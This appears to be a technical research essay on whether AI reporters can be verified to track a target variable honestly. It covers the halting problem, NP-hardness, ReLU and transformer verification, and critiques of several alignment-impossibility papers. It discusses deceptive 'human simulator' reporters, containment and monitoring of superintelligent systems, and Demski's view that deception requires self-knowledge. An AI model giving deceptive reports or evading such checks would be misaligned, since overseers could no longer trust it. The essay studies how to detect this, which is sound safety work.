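This program stops on every input, because it never simulates more than t steps of M. If M never halts, the report equals v for every t. If M halts at step k, the report is right for every t below k and wrong from k onwards. So p tracks on all t exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that decided tracking would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to handle programs that always stop.

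Requiring the program to be fast would not help. If we let t be the length of the input, p runs in polynomial time and the argument still works. The difficulty is that the verifier has no general way to check infinitely many values of t, although it can check any particular t by running the program. The target variable is not vague, since the verifier can read the line that defines v and the lines that compute r.

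### Finding a mismatch and confirming that there is none

If p fails to track, a verifier can establish this by trying t = 0, 1, 2 and so on until r differs from v. For programs that may run forever on some inputs, it can run each input for a few more steps in turn, and it will still find any input on which the program stops with a wrong report. It may never be able to establish that a program gives no answer on some input, because however long the program has run, it might still stop later.

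No general algorithm can calculate from a program's code the largest input the verifier needs to check for a mismatch. If one could, running the program on every input up to that size would decide tracking, which is undecidable.

Even a small machine can delay the first wrong report for a very long time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes machines from the *busy beaver* competition, in which people look for small Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. One machine with five working states halts after 47,176,870 steps. If we use it as M, the program p gives a correct report for every t below 47,176,870 and a wrong one for every t after that. With a six-state machine from 2010, the first wrong report comes after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ correct ones, so no physical search could reach it.

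Confirming that a program tracks is harder in principle than finding a mismatch. Suppose a checker eventually approved every program that tracks and never approved one that doesn't. If we ran it alongside a search for a mismatch, one of the two would always finish, so we could decide whether any given program tracks. But tracking is undecidable, so every sound checker must fail to approve some program that tracks.

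A checker could, for example, approve a program only if it finds a formal proof that r always equals v. Such a checker is sound as long as its axioms are true, but in some programs r always equals v and the axioms can't prove it. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats the theorem as a separate barrier to verification.

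### What remains decidable

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem leaves open whether a machine can settle particular cases. For any one program, either the algorithm "print yes" or the algorithm "print no" gives the right answer about tracking. A proof about that program can show which one is right, and for `a` the proof is one line long.

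Research on busy beavers has settled many particular cases of the halting problem, although the general problem is undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2016 that about 40 five-state machines were unresolved because nobody had proved that they run forever. In 2024 the volunteers of the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them and confirmed with a computer-checked proof that no halting five-state machine runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. The project's methods still leave many six-state machines unresolved.

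An algorithm may also work for a restricted class of programs, even one that allows infinitely many inputs. In 1951 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides whether any statement built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, together with "and", "or", "not" and "for every", is true. It applies to networks whose weights are exact fractions and that use only additions, multiplications and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For such a network, the algorithm can decide whether r equals an internal value v for every real-valued input. The difficulty with p arises because its computation grows without limit as its input grows, whereas a network of fixed size performs the same number of operations on every input.

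Bounding the inputs also restores decidability if the program always halts, because a verifier can then test all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits, as in the toy example. Melo and colleagues correctly apply this argument to neural networks, but they also claim that a guarantee of halting makes the other non-trivial properties of a system decidable. The program p is a counterexample, since it always halts and its tracking is undecidable. Their claim also requires bounded inputs.

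The same assumption matters for agents, systems that call a language model in a loop and feed the results of each action back into it. Questions about a loop may be undecidable even if it is certain to end, when the number of rounds depends on an unlimited input. If the developers stop the loop after at most T rounds, and the agent reads at most L bits in each, there are at most about 2ᵀᴸ histories to check. Melo and colleagues recommend using a step counter to stop the loop and suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit on the computation, but a single machine doing a billion checks a second would take about 38 million years to do 2⁸⁰ checks.

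For any fixed digital network with a fixed input size, then, whether it tracks is decidable, and the relevant limits are on running time, such as NP-hardness.

### Undecidability arguments about AI

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to containing a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. They consider a procedure that takes a program R and its input D, blocks the run if it would harm humans, and allows it otherwise. To show that no such procedure can exist, they describe a program that runs an arbitrary machine T on an input I and then harms humans. This program causes harm if and only if T halts on I, so a procedure that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem.

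This part of the argument is valid, and it is a direct reduction that doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. The program is the same every time, and only the machine and input supplied to it vary. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate any Turing machine and has some harmful action available. These assumptions aren't quite enough, because they don't link the harmful action to the result of the simulation. A Python interpreter can simulate any Turing machine, given enough memory, but the result affects whether harm occurs only if the program takes a harmful action depending on that result. A superintelligence that could simulate every machine but provably never took the harmful action would be easy to classify as harmless. The conclusion does follow for a system that will carry out any program it receives, including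 one that ends in a harmful action.

The definition of containment is also strict because it requires the procedure to allow every harmless run. A guard that allows a run only after finding a proof that the run is harmless would block some harmless runs, but it would never allow a harmful one if its model of the world was correct. Alfonseca and colleagues worry that containment could mean giving up the benefits of the system, and an overcautious guard would sacrifice some of those benefits. The size of the loss depends on how often the guard cannot find a proof for a useful action, which we cannot estimate from the undecidability result.

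Undecidability doesn't follow for a fixed finite system. If the operators switch the machine off after a set number of steps, a simulation of that many steps shows whether the program reaches its harmful action in time. Simulating the machine's effects on the outside world would take vastly more computation and might be impossible in practice, but that wouldn't make the question undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes of programs as useless for superintelligence, partly because such systems are written in general-purpose languages. But a program written in a general-purpose language can still be verified. The seL4 operating-system kernel is written mostly in C, and its developers have proved that its code meets a formal specification.

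Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it concerns only outputs, but thinks it should cover the computation too. For example, a machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then produce a harmless output. Anyone watching the tape would learn the secret, although another machine with the same outputs might never reveal it. Containment in this sense is a syntactic property, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox makes a similar point about intelligence, which he suspects depends on speed. A version of ChatGPT that took a year over each reply might seem less intelligent than the real one, even if the replies were identical.

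Fox's objection to the use of Rice's theorem is correct, and it also applies to tracking. Fox concludes that the decidability of containment remains open, but a direct reduction from the halting problem can settle it. For any machine M, we can build a program that simulates M in a code that never spells out the secret, and that writes the secret on the tape only if M halts. This program leaks the secret exactly when M halts, so no algorithm can decide containment for every program. A version of this reduction should also work for intelligence. We would modify an intelligent program to produce nonsense on inputs of length t whenever M has halted within t steps. The argument needs a definition of intelligence that tolerates the small delay for the simulation and excludes programs that produce nonsense on all long inputs.

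Gumbau Mezquita addresses the objection that real computers are finite. He concedes that an exhaustive search can decide the safety of any one fixed finite system, but argues that verification across all finite systems is still impossible, because of a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A *finite structure* in this theorem is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a table recording which symbol each memory cell holds at each moment. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. (First-order logic can express "for every object" and "for some object", but not "for every set of objects".)

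The proof is again a reduction from the halting problem. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from its starting tape through each permitted step to a halting state. This sentence can be true in a finite structure only if M halts, because a run that never ends does not fit into a finite table. So its negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. The program p is similar in that each value of t requires only a finite check, but there is no limit on t.

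Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore shows that restricting a problem to finite systems doesn't by itself make it decidable when their size has no bound. The theorem doesn't imply undecidability for one network on one computer, or even for all the systems that fit in a stated amount of memory, since there are only finitely many of those. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system able to modify itself may not stay in the configuration that somebody has checked. This is a fair concern about a certificate for one version, but a check of every system that fits in the stated memory also covers the modified system if it still fits.

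He then turns to self-modification. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its next version, and let P be a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under some conditions on Φ and P, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status under P. One condition is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ preserves the program's status under P" and is sound for arbitrary programs.

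He infers from it that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose function eventually stops changing. This doesn't follow, as an example shows. Let P be the property of always outputting two equal numbers. Let Φ add 1 to both numbers, except that it replaces any pair beginning with 0 by (1, 2). Φ meets the conditions of the theorem because it turns the safe program that always outputs (0, 0) into an unsafe one. If we start instead from the program that always outputs (1, 1), later versions output (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. The function never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that every version is safe. The theorem rules out a method that works for all starting programs, but he applies it to each program separately.

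Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by a second AI system leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and so would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a short program that always stops, however complicated the system that supplies them. He discusses this arrangement as *proof-carrying code*, in which a system must attach a proof of safety before it acts, and objects that the system could not then take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This makes the arrangement incomplete, but the checker remains sound.

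Other papers draw similar conclusions of varying strength. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's theorem and the halting problem to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This argument applies to each individual system a limit on algorithms that must handle all systems. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of impossibility theorems and conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. They are right about guarantees from a universal checker, but reading the code of `a` gives a complete guarantee that `a` tracks. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, takes a position that is easier to defend. He uses undecidability and other hardness results to argue against a general procedure for certifying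 AI systems, and adds that these results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

### Building from proved components

Melo and colleagues conclude from undecidability that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems after training. They propose building systems only by combining a finite set of components and operations that provably preserve a desired property. Every system built this way has the property, and developers can build an unlimited number of them.

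The method works well for halting. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and activations, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. A single proof covers all possible weights. Melo and colleagues give another example, in which a final operation forces an image classifier's output to lie between 0 and 1 so that users can read it as a probability. This guarantee also holds for all weights, but it doesn't make the probability accurate.

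Tracking depends on the weights. Suppose that the reporter in the toy vault computes its answer from the internal bit z and the image bit as

r = a · z + b · image.

With a = 1 and b = 0 the reporter is a direct translator, and with a = 0 and b = 1 it is a human simulator. Both use two multiplications and one addition, so a proof that covers these operations for all weights cannot establish that the reporter tracks z. The proof would have to be about the particular weights that training produced, which is the verification problem the method was meant to avoid.

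Correct components can also combine into a dishonest system. For example, if one component correctly computes whether the camera shows a diamond and a second correctly copies its input, each meets its specification, but together they are a human simulator. To rule this out, the specifications of all the components involved would have to refer to the same target variable. A programmer could arrange this in a hand-written program, but in a trained network somebody would first have to find out which internal quantity is the target variable.

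When such proofs are unavailable, Melo and colleagues suggest filtering outputs with a *judge* function J(i, o), which returns true or false for an input i and a proposed output o. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed answer that the judge accepts. As long as the system and the judge both halt, and the judge accepts at least one answer for each input, the judge accepts every final output.

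The filter replaces one claim about all inputs with a separate check on each input as it arrives, so the number of possible inputs no longer matters. It could also repair p by comparing r with v on each run and outputting v when they differ. The resulting program provably tracks on every t. Undecidability therefore doesn't prevent anyone from writing a program that tracks, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program does.

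The repair to p works because the filter can read v, but the judge that Melo and colleagues describe receives only the input and the output. In the vault, it would have to determine from the plan and the footage whether the answer "the diamond is safe" was true. If it relies on what people can conclude from the footage, it will approve the human simulator's answer even when a photograph hides the theft. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. If developers extend the judge to read the internal state too, and it can work out v from that state, the judge already contains a direct translator, and the system could output the judge's value of v.

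## The cost of checking a network of fixed size

For a network of fixed size, a verifier that can compute the target variable v can decide whether the report r tracks it by trying every input, but this takes far too long even for very small networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes ACAS Xu, a set of networks that give aircraft turn advice to prevent collisions. Each network has only 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input. If each number takes 32 bits, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 5 × 10³¹ years.

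A verifier could save time by reasoning about the network instead of trying every input. This works for many networks, but most complexity theorists think no method of reasoning is fast for every network. Their belief rests on the satisfiability problem, which one can turn into a question about reporters.

### From formulas to reporters

Let f be any formula built from n Boolean variables with "and", "or" and "not". The following system reports v correctly except where f is true. The operator `^` gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

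```
def system(x):       # x is a list of n bits
    v = x[0]         # target variable
    r = v ^ f(x)     # report: v, flipped if f(x) is true
    return r
```

The report tracks v on all 2ⁿ inputs exactly when f is unsatisfiable, meaning that no input makes it true. Writing the system takes hardly longer than writing f, so a fast method for deciding whether a reporter tracks v on every input would also quickly decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

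A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would yield one for every problem in NP. NP would then equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

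Deciding whether a reporter ever fails is therefore NP-complete, since the problem is in NP and the reduction makes it NP-hard. The complementary problem, deciding whether the reporter tracks on every input, is coNP-complete. Finding a failing input takes modestly more work than deciding whether one exists. One can fix the first bit to 0, check whether a failure remains, switch the bit to 1 if not, and repeat for each remaining bit, which takes about n decisions.

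Here is the construction for a formula with three variables:

f = (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or c)

The target variable is v = a.

| a | b | c | f | v | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

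The reporter fails on three of the eight inputs. If we add a fourth clause, "and not c", the formula becomes unsatisfiable. The first clause requires a or b to be true, either of which forces c to be true, but the fourth clause requires c to be false. The new reporter therefore tracks v, and this argument proves it without the table. However, no known method finds such an argument quickly for every unsatisfiable formula, and some of these formulas may have no short argument.

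Each clause in this example contains at most two variables. A fast algorithm exists for such formulas, however many variables they have in total. The problem becomes NP-complete once clauses may contain three variables, so a reporter that is easy to check can look very similar to one that is hard to check.

Checking the reporter in the reduction is hard even though the verifier can read all the code and one line defines v exactly. The hardness also doesn't depend on a reporter rigged to flip its answers. In the enlarged vault example, if a photograph permanently covers the lens and `taken` is f(plan), the camera always shows a diamond and the human simulator always answers "safe". The verifier can easily see that `return image` is a human simulator. But to decide whether it ever gives a false report, the verifier has to decide whether any plan leads to a theft, which is again satisfiability.

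Counting the failures is harder still. The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates for a question in NP. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is #P-complete. In the construction above, each satisfying assignment is one failing input, so counting failures is #P-complete too. This remains true even when every clause has only two variables, although finding a single failure is then easy. Random tests can estimate the failure rate, but computing it exactly is as hard as counting the failures, since the rate is the count divided by 2ⁿ.

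### The same problem in ReLU networks

A small ReLU network can carry out this whole construction. For inputs of 0 and 1, define

g = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − c) − ReLU(b − c).

Each ReLU term equals 1 if its clause of the three-clause formula is false, and 0 if it is true. So g equals 1 when the formula is true and is zero or negative otherwise, and f = ReLU(g) is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The report r = ReLU(v − f) + ReLU(f − v) equals v when f = 0 and the opposite bit when f = 1.

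If the inputs can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, a = b = c = ½ also gives g = 1, although "half true" is not a valid assignment. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the network can use it to flag invalid inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of test problems that uses this kind of encoding for 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. The answers are known in advance, so the organisers can use them to catch bugs in verifiers.

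Guy Katz and colleagues published the hardness result for ReLU networks in 2017, together with a verifier called Reluplex. As Agarwal (2026) reports in *No Certificate for Alignment*, they proved that verification is NP-complete for linear specifications, even over bounded inputs. A linear specification sets limits on weighted sums of inputs and outputs. For a network that outputs both r and v, an example is "The difference between r and v is never more than 0.1."

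### Transformers and the length of the input

Language models use the transformer architecture, which accepts texts of varying length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each position in the text attends only to the position with the highest score. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory at most exponential in the size of the input. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result doesn't depend on assuming P ≠ NP.

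The proof uses transformers that recognise records of very long computations. For example, a text can record a binary counter of 2ⁿ digits as it counts up from zero, with one row for each state and a column number beside each digit. To check a digit, the transformer attends to the most recent place where the same column number appeared, which is the digit directly above. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n can check the whole record this way, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 4 billion when n = 5.

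A model with a limited context window cannot read such a text, so the EXPSPACE result doesn't apply to it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that, for one common theoretical class of transformers, it is undecidable whether a transformer accepts at least one text, but the problem becomes decidable once the text has a maximum length. It is NP-complete if running time is measured against the maximum length itself, and NEXPTIME-complete (solvable in exponential time by a machine that may guess) if it is measured against the number of digits needed to write that length down. For a limit of a million tokens, these two numbers are a million and seven. The first is more informative for a deployed model, since even a single run on a full-length text takes at least a million steps. By that measure, checking a transformer with a limited context window is about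 as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied.

### What current verifiers can check

Practical verifiers avoid listing inputs by bounding each neuron over a whole region of inputs at once. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, so it loses information about how the values are related. If r is an exact copy of v and both range from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic bounds r − v only between −1 and 1. Verifiers of the CROWN family write each bound as a linear function of the network's inputs, so the two copies cancel and the difference comes out as zero.

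If a ReLU neuron's input stays positive or stays negative throughout the region, the neuron is linear there and the bounds stay exact. Otherwise the verifier can bound the neuron roughly, or split the problem into a positive and a negative case and bound each separately. Splitting on k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which makes the worst case exponential, but good bounds often rule out large groups of cases early. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with this kind of splitting and runs on graphics processors. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the state of the art.

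α,β-CROWN won the 2025 competition, where seven tools tried to prove or refute stated properties of given networks. These were some of the tasks:

| Test set | Parameters per network | Property | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same label | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | rules about the turn advice over ranges of the five inputs | 116 seconds |
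| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | the label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every colour value | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | the label survives small changes to one image | 100 seconds |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 tasks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The score is measured relative to the best tool on each test set, so it is not the percentage of tasks solved. Even that percentage would be weak evidence about networks in general, because proposers often removed tasks that were too easy.

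The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties checked concerned only small changes to particular images. One test set required the property to hold over the entire bounded range of a control system's states, but its networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and the systems had two to six state variables. Verifiers can handle either a fairly large network near a given input or a small network over its whole domain. Verifying that a reporter tracks v on every realistic plan would require checking a large network over a wide range of inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these tools still largely could not handle transformers, and the two networks in the ViT test set had only two or three layers.

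One entrant, the black-box tool SobolBox, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and declares a property proved if it finds no violation. It came last, with 55 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The number rose to 437 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a rounding tolerance of one millionth was allowed. They added this second scoring because the same input sometimes gave slightly different outputs on different hardware. A proof about a fixed network may therefore hold only for one way of rounding.

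The competition's format describes properties of outputs, but it can also be used to check internal variables. In one test set, the property also depended on the inputs, so its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. Similarly, one can add an output equal to r − v and check whether it always stays near zero. A current verifier could attempt this check without modification on a small network whose v somebody has already identified.

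### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems over an open-ended input domain can be sound, complete and tractable (running in time polynomial in the size of the system) at once. Two theorems support this trilemma. The first, the "semantic barrier", is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. This follows from the result of Katz and colleagues for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, and from Rice's theorem for architectures that can simulate any Turing machine. The second, the "statistical barrier", is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because it can make only polynomially many queries and some misaligned system will agree with an aligned one on all of them.

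Each theorem rules out a verifier with all three properties, so the semantic barrier alone is enough to establish the trilemma. Agarwal nevertheless claims that the barriers are independent and that the statistical one would remain even if P equalled NP. That would be an important result, but the proof doesn't establish it. The proof assumes that the verifier uses only the system's answers to queries, whereas Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself.

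In the paper's own example, a system with parameter θ receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so Agarwal concludes that no verifier can tell them apart without a query in that interval. But a white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which takes one step and always gives the right answer.

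Even a black-box verifier can solve this example with a single query. The definition of alignment includes the number 0.05, so the verifier knows it and can query the next larger number that the computer can represent. The output is 1 exactly when θ ≤ 0.05. Agarwal derives a minimum share of aligned systems that a verifier must reject, 1/(2(n + 1)) after n queries, but chooses the boundary between aligned and misaligned only after the verifier has fixed its queries. The minimum doesn't apply to a verifier that knows the boundary beforehand.

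Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Simple interval bounds proved the property for smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, but not for larger ones. For the whole square, they guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the statistical barrier predicts. But the barrier is a theorem about queries, and it doesn't apply to interval bounds because they use the network's weights. The 32 neurons divide the square into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear within each region, so its minimum there lies at a corner. A program could check all the corners in well under a second. The experiment shows that interval bounds are loose, a problem that CROWN was designed to reduce.

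For white-box verifiers, the only part of the trilemma that still holds is the hardness that the formula reduction already establishes. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time verifier is sound and complete for all reporters. For black-box verifiers, rare failures in unpredictable places remain an obstacle. Agarwal sensibly recommends that a safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up and which inputs it covers.

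### Instructions with several meanings

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) applies satisfiability to the instructions that an AI system receives. In Young's model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints say which combinations are allowed. *Semantic self-verification* is the task of deciding whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints. Young turns each variable of a formula into a term, its two truth values into the term's two meanings, and each clause into a constraint. The constraints can then all be satisfied exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the task is NP-complete.

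The proof is correct, but it mostly restates the satisfiability problem in new terms. The statement's self-reference adds no difficulty, because one can ask whether the constraints are consistent without the statement. The result applies to ordinary instructions only if they produce large sets of interdependent constraints.

Young's illustration doesn't. An AI system must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" means either providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

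- If "helpful" means providing what users request, "privacy" cannot mean not recording.
- If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving best interests.

Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and choosing "best interests" is enough to satisfy them. Each constraint involves only two terms, so a fast algorithm would still work if the list had thousands of terms.

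Young infers that a system that responds quickly to complex instructions "cannot possibly be performing complete verification". This doesn't follow from NP-completeness, which concerns how running time grows in the worst case as instances get larger. Thirty terms with two meanings each have about a billion combinations of meanings, which a computer could check in seconds. An AI system's constitution, a written list of principles that developers use in training, is also the same for every conversation, so developers could check its consistency once in advance.

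Following instructions also differs from this search because a system that already has an interpretation only needs to check it against each constraint, which is fast. Young compares an instruction to find ways in which a response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" to a satisfiability problem with seven-part clauses. But a reviewer who already has the response needs to answer seven questions about it. Those questions may be hard because the words are vague or the facts are missing, and the reduction doesn't address either difficulty.

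Consistency also doesn't guarantee that an interpretation is the intended one. Young therefore defines a stricter problem, *semantic uniqueness*, the problem of deciding whether at least one valid interpretation exists and all valid ones agree on the terms that matter for safety. Young conjectures that it is complete for DP, a class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question. In the example, the valid interpretations disagree about "privacy", and Young suggests that the system should then stop or ask a person which meaning applies. This seems more useful than checking consistency alone, and it is just as easy for a short list of rules.

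### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness concerns families of systems of increasing size, so it doesn't establish whether one particular trained network is hard to verify. The same limit applies to Yao's 2025 proof, which Großmann cites, that checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete for some expressive policies.

Satisfiability problems can be much harder in the worst case than in typical cases. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Yet the standard methods fail on a formula with only 2,550 variables that makes the obviously false claim that 51 pigeons can fit into 50 holes with no two sharing a hole. The difficulty depends on whether the structure of the problem suits the solver.

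Verification time depends on how a network computes its function as well as on which function it computes. One test set in the 2025 competition came from ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to make verification harder without changing its outputs. The rewriting increases the number of neurons whose sign the verifier cannot determine from the bounds. Another test set included networks trained with methods intended to make them easier to verify.

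Restricting the architecture can also make checking easier. In a neural additive model, each component network reads one input feature and the output is the sum of the components. If the features vary independently, a verifier can find the lowest possible output by minimising each component separately. Refaeli and colleagues study the harder task of finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction whatever values the others take. For general networks this can require exponentially many verification queries, each of them NP-hard, while for additive models the number of queries grows only linearly. They prove that the task becomes as hard as for general networks if components may read even a fixed number of features together, but they give efficient methods for components that overlap sparsely. Such restrictions usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and nobody has shown that a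 model as capable as a large language model could have this form.

Young rejects the appeal to typical cases because adversaries look for the worst ones, as with prompts that break a model's safety training. A low average failure rate does give little protection against a search for failures. But a system can fail on some inputs without being hard to verify. If attackers find failures easily, a verifier probably can too. Worst-case hardness matters most when failures exist and nobody can find them with a reasonable search.

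Such cases could arise even if nobody designed the reporter maliciously. Suppose the vault opens for anyone who types a long random password, and its controller stores only a *hash* of the password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and believed infeasible to reverse. A predictor that models the controller correctly will predict a theft for plans that contain the password. If only those plans lead to a theft hidden behind a photograph, the human simulator fails only on them. Even a verifier with the complete code would have to find the password to produce a plan on which the simulator fails.

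The direct translator in the same vault is easy to verify. Its code is `return z`, so proving that it reports z on every plan takes one line, however complicated the computation that produced z. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how the report relates to the target variable, and a complex predictor doesn't necessarily make verification hard. Someone who receives an arbitrary reporter may face the worst case, but developers who can choose the reporter can look for one with a short proof of correctness, if they know which part of the network holds z.

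## How hard an honest reporter is to run and to find

Developers can choose an easily verified reporter only if some honest reporter runs in reasonable time and training can find it. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when the correct translation of the predictor's state is arbitrarily complex. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that this seems to make the problem intractable by assumption, since no training process can produce a program too large for it to consider. He tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that the translation of what a predictor *knows* cannot be too complex. His argument depends on how knowledge is defined, and he considered three definitions.

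### Three meanings of "the predictor knows"

The broadest definition, *probabilistic knowledge*, includes everything that correlates with the predictor's state. If the state records how a row of dominoes stands, the predictor "knows" which of them will fall, even if it never worked this out. A reporter would have to do all such inference itself, which looks intractable. For example, a state that records a Boolean formula determines whether the formula is satisfiable, so reporting everything that follows from the state is NP-hard. The definition is safe because it covers everything the predictor could be concealing. But the worry is about facts the predictor has that people lack, so Demski concluded that a reporter doesn't need to do all this inference.

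*Computationally accessible knowledge* is what a slightly different version of the system could report. Suppose a system has a book that describes a fast sorting method. It can look up the method and use it to speed up a program. If it has only an encrypted copy of the book and no key, it cannot do this, even though the copy contains the same information.

The narrowest definition, *knowledge of knowledge*, requires the system to know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer chemistry questions correctly, but the person doesn't know that. Demski argues that deception requires such awareness, because a deceiver must know that a close version of itself could tell the truth. If so, eliciting this narrower kind of knowledge might prevent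 deception. It might also make the translator easier to find, not just easier to run.

Demski had no formal definition of knowledge of knowledge. One could require the predictor's state to contain a program that reads v, but a reporter would then have to find this program and distinguish it from one that reads the image, which is the original problem. The protection would also be weaker, because in the toy vault the human simulator answers "safe" during a hidden theft even though nothing in its code represents that a different answer would be honest.

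### L-knowledge

Demski's formal definition of computationally accessible knowledge uses the predictor's *execution trace*, the full record of its computation on one input. Consider a program that reads the trace and outputs two bits. The first is 1 if the program commits to an answer and 0 if it declines. The second is its answer for a yes-or-no variable v, and it must be right whenever the program commits. Let K be the program's length in bits and T the number of steps it takes. The predictor has *L-knowledge* of v on an input x if some such program commits on x and

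K + log₂ T < L.

For example, a program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + log₂ 8 = 9. The predictor then has L-knowledge of v for every L above 9. Another program may score lower, so 9 is only an upper bound on the lowest score. A program of length 4 that runs for 64 steps scores 4 + log₂ 64 = 10, so it would not lower that bound.

The program must be allowed to decline. Otherwise it would have to answer correctly on every input, and a predictor that lacked the information on a single input would count as not knowing v on any input. Requiring a correct answer only on x would be too weak, because either "print 1" or "print 0" is always correct there.

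Encrypted information fails the test when L is low enough. Suppose the trace contains v only in encrypted form, and a program given the 128-bit key could read it with a score of 300. Without being given the key, a program can contain it, which adds 128 bits to K, or try every key, which multiplies T by up to 2¹²⁸ and so adds up to 128 to log₂ T. The score is about 428 either way, unless the encryption has a weakness.

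A single limit L on K + log₂ T can also admit programs that are far too slow to run. An honest translator for a large network might be a million bits long, so L would have to be over a million to include it. The short program that tries every key would then pass too, although it could take more than 10²² years at a billion keys per second. Separate limits on K and T would exclude that program.

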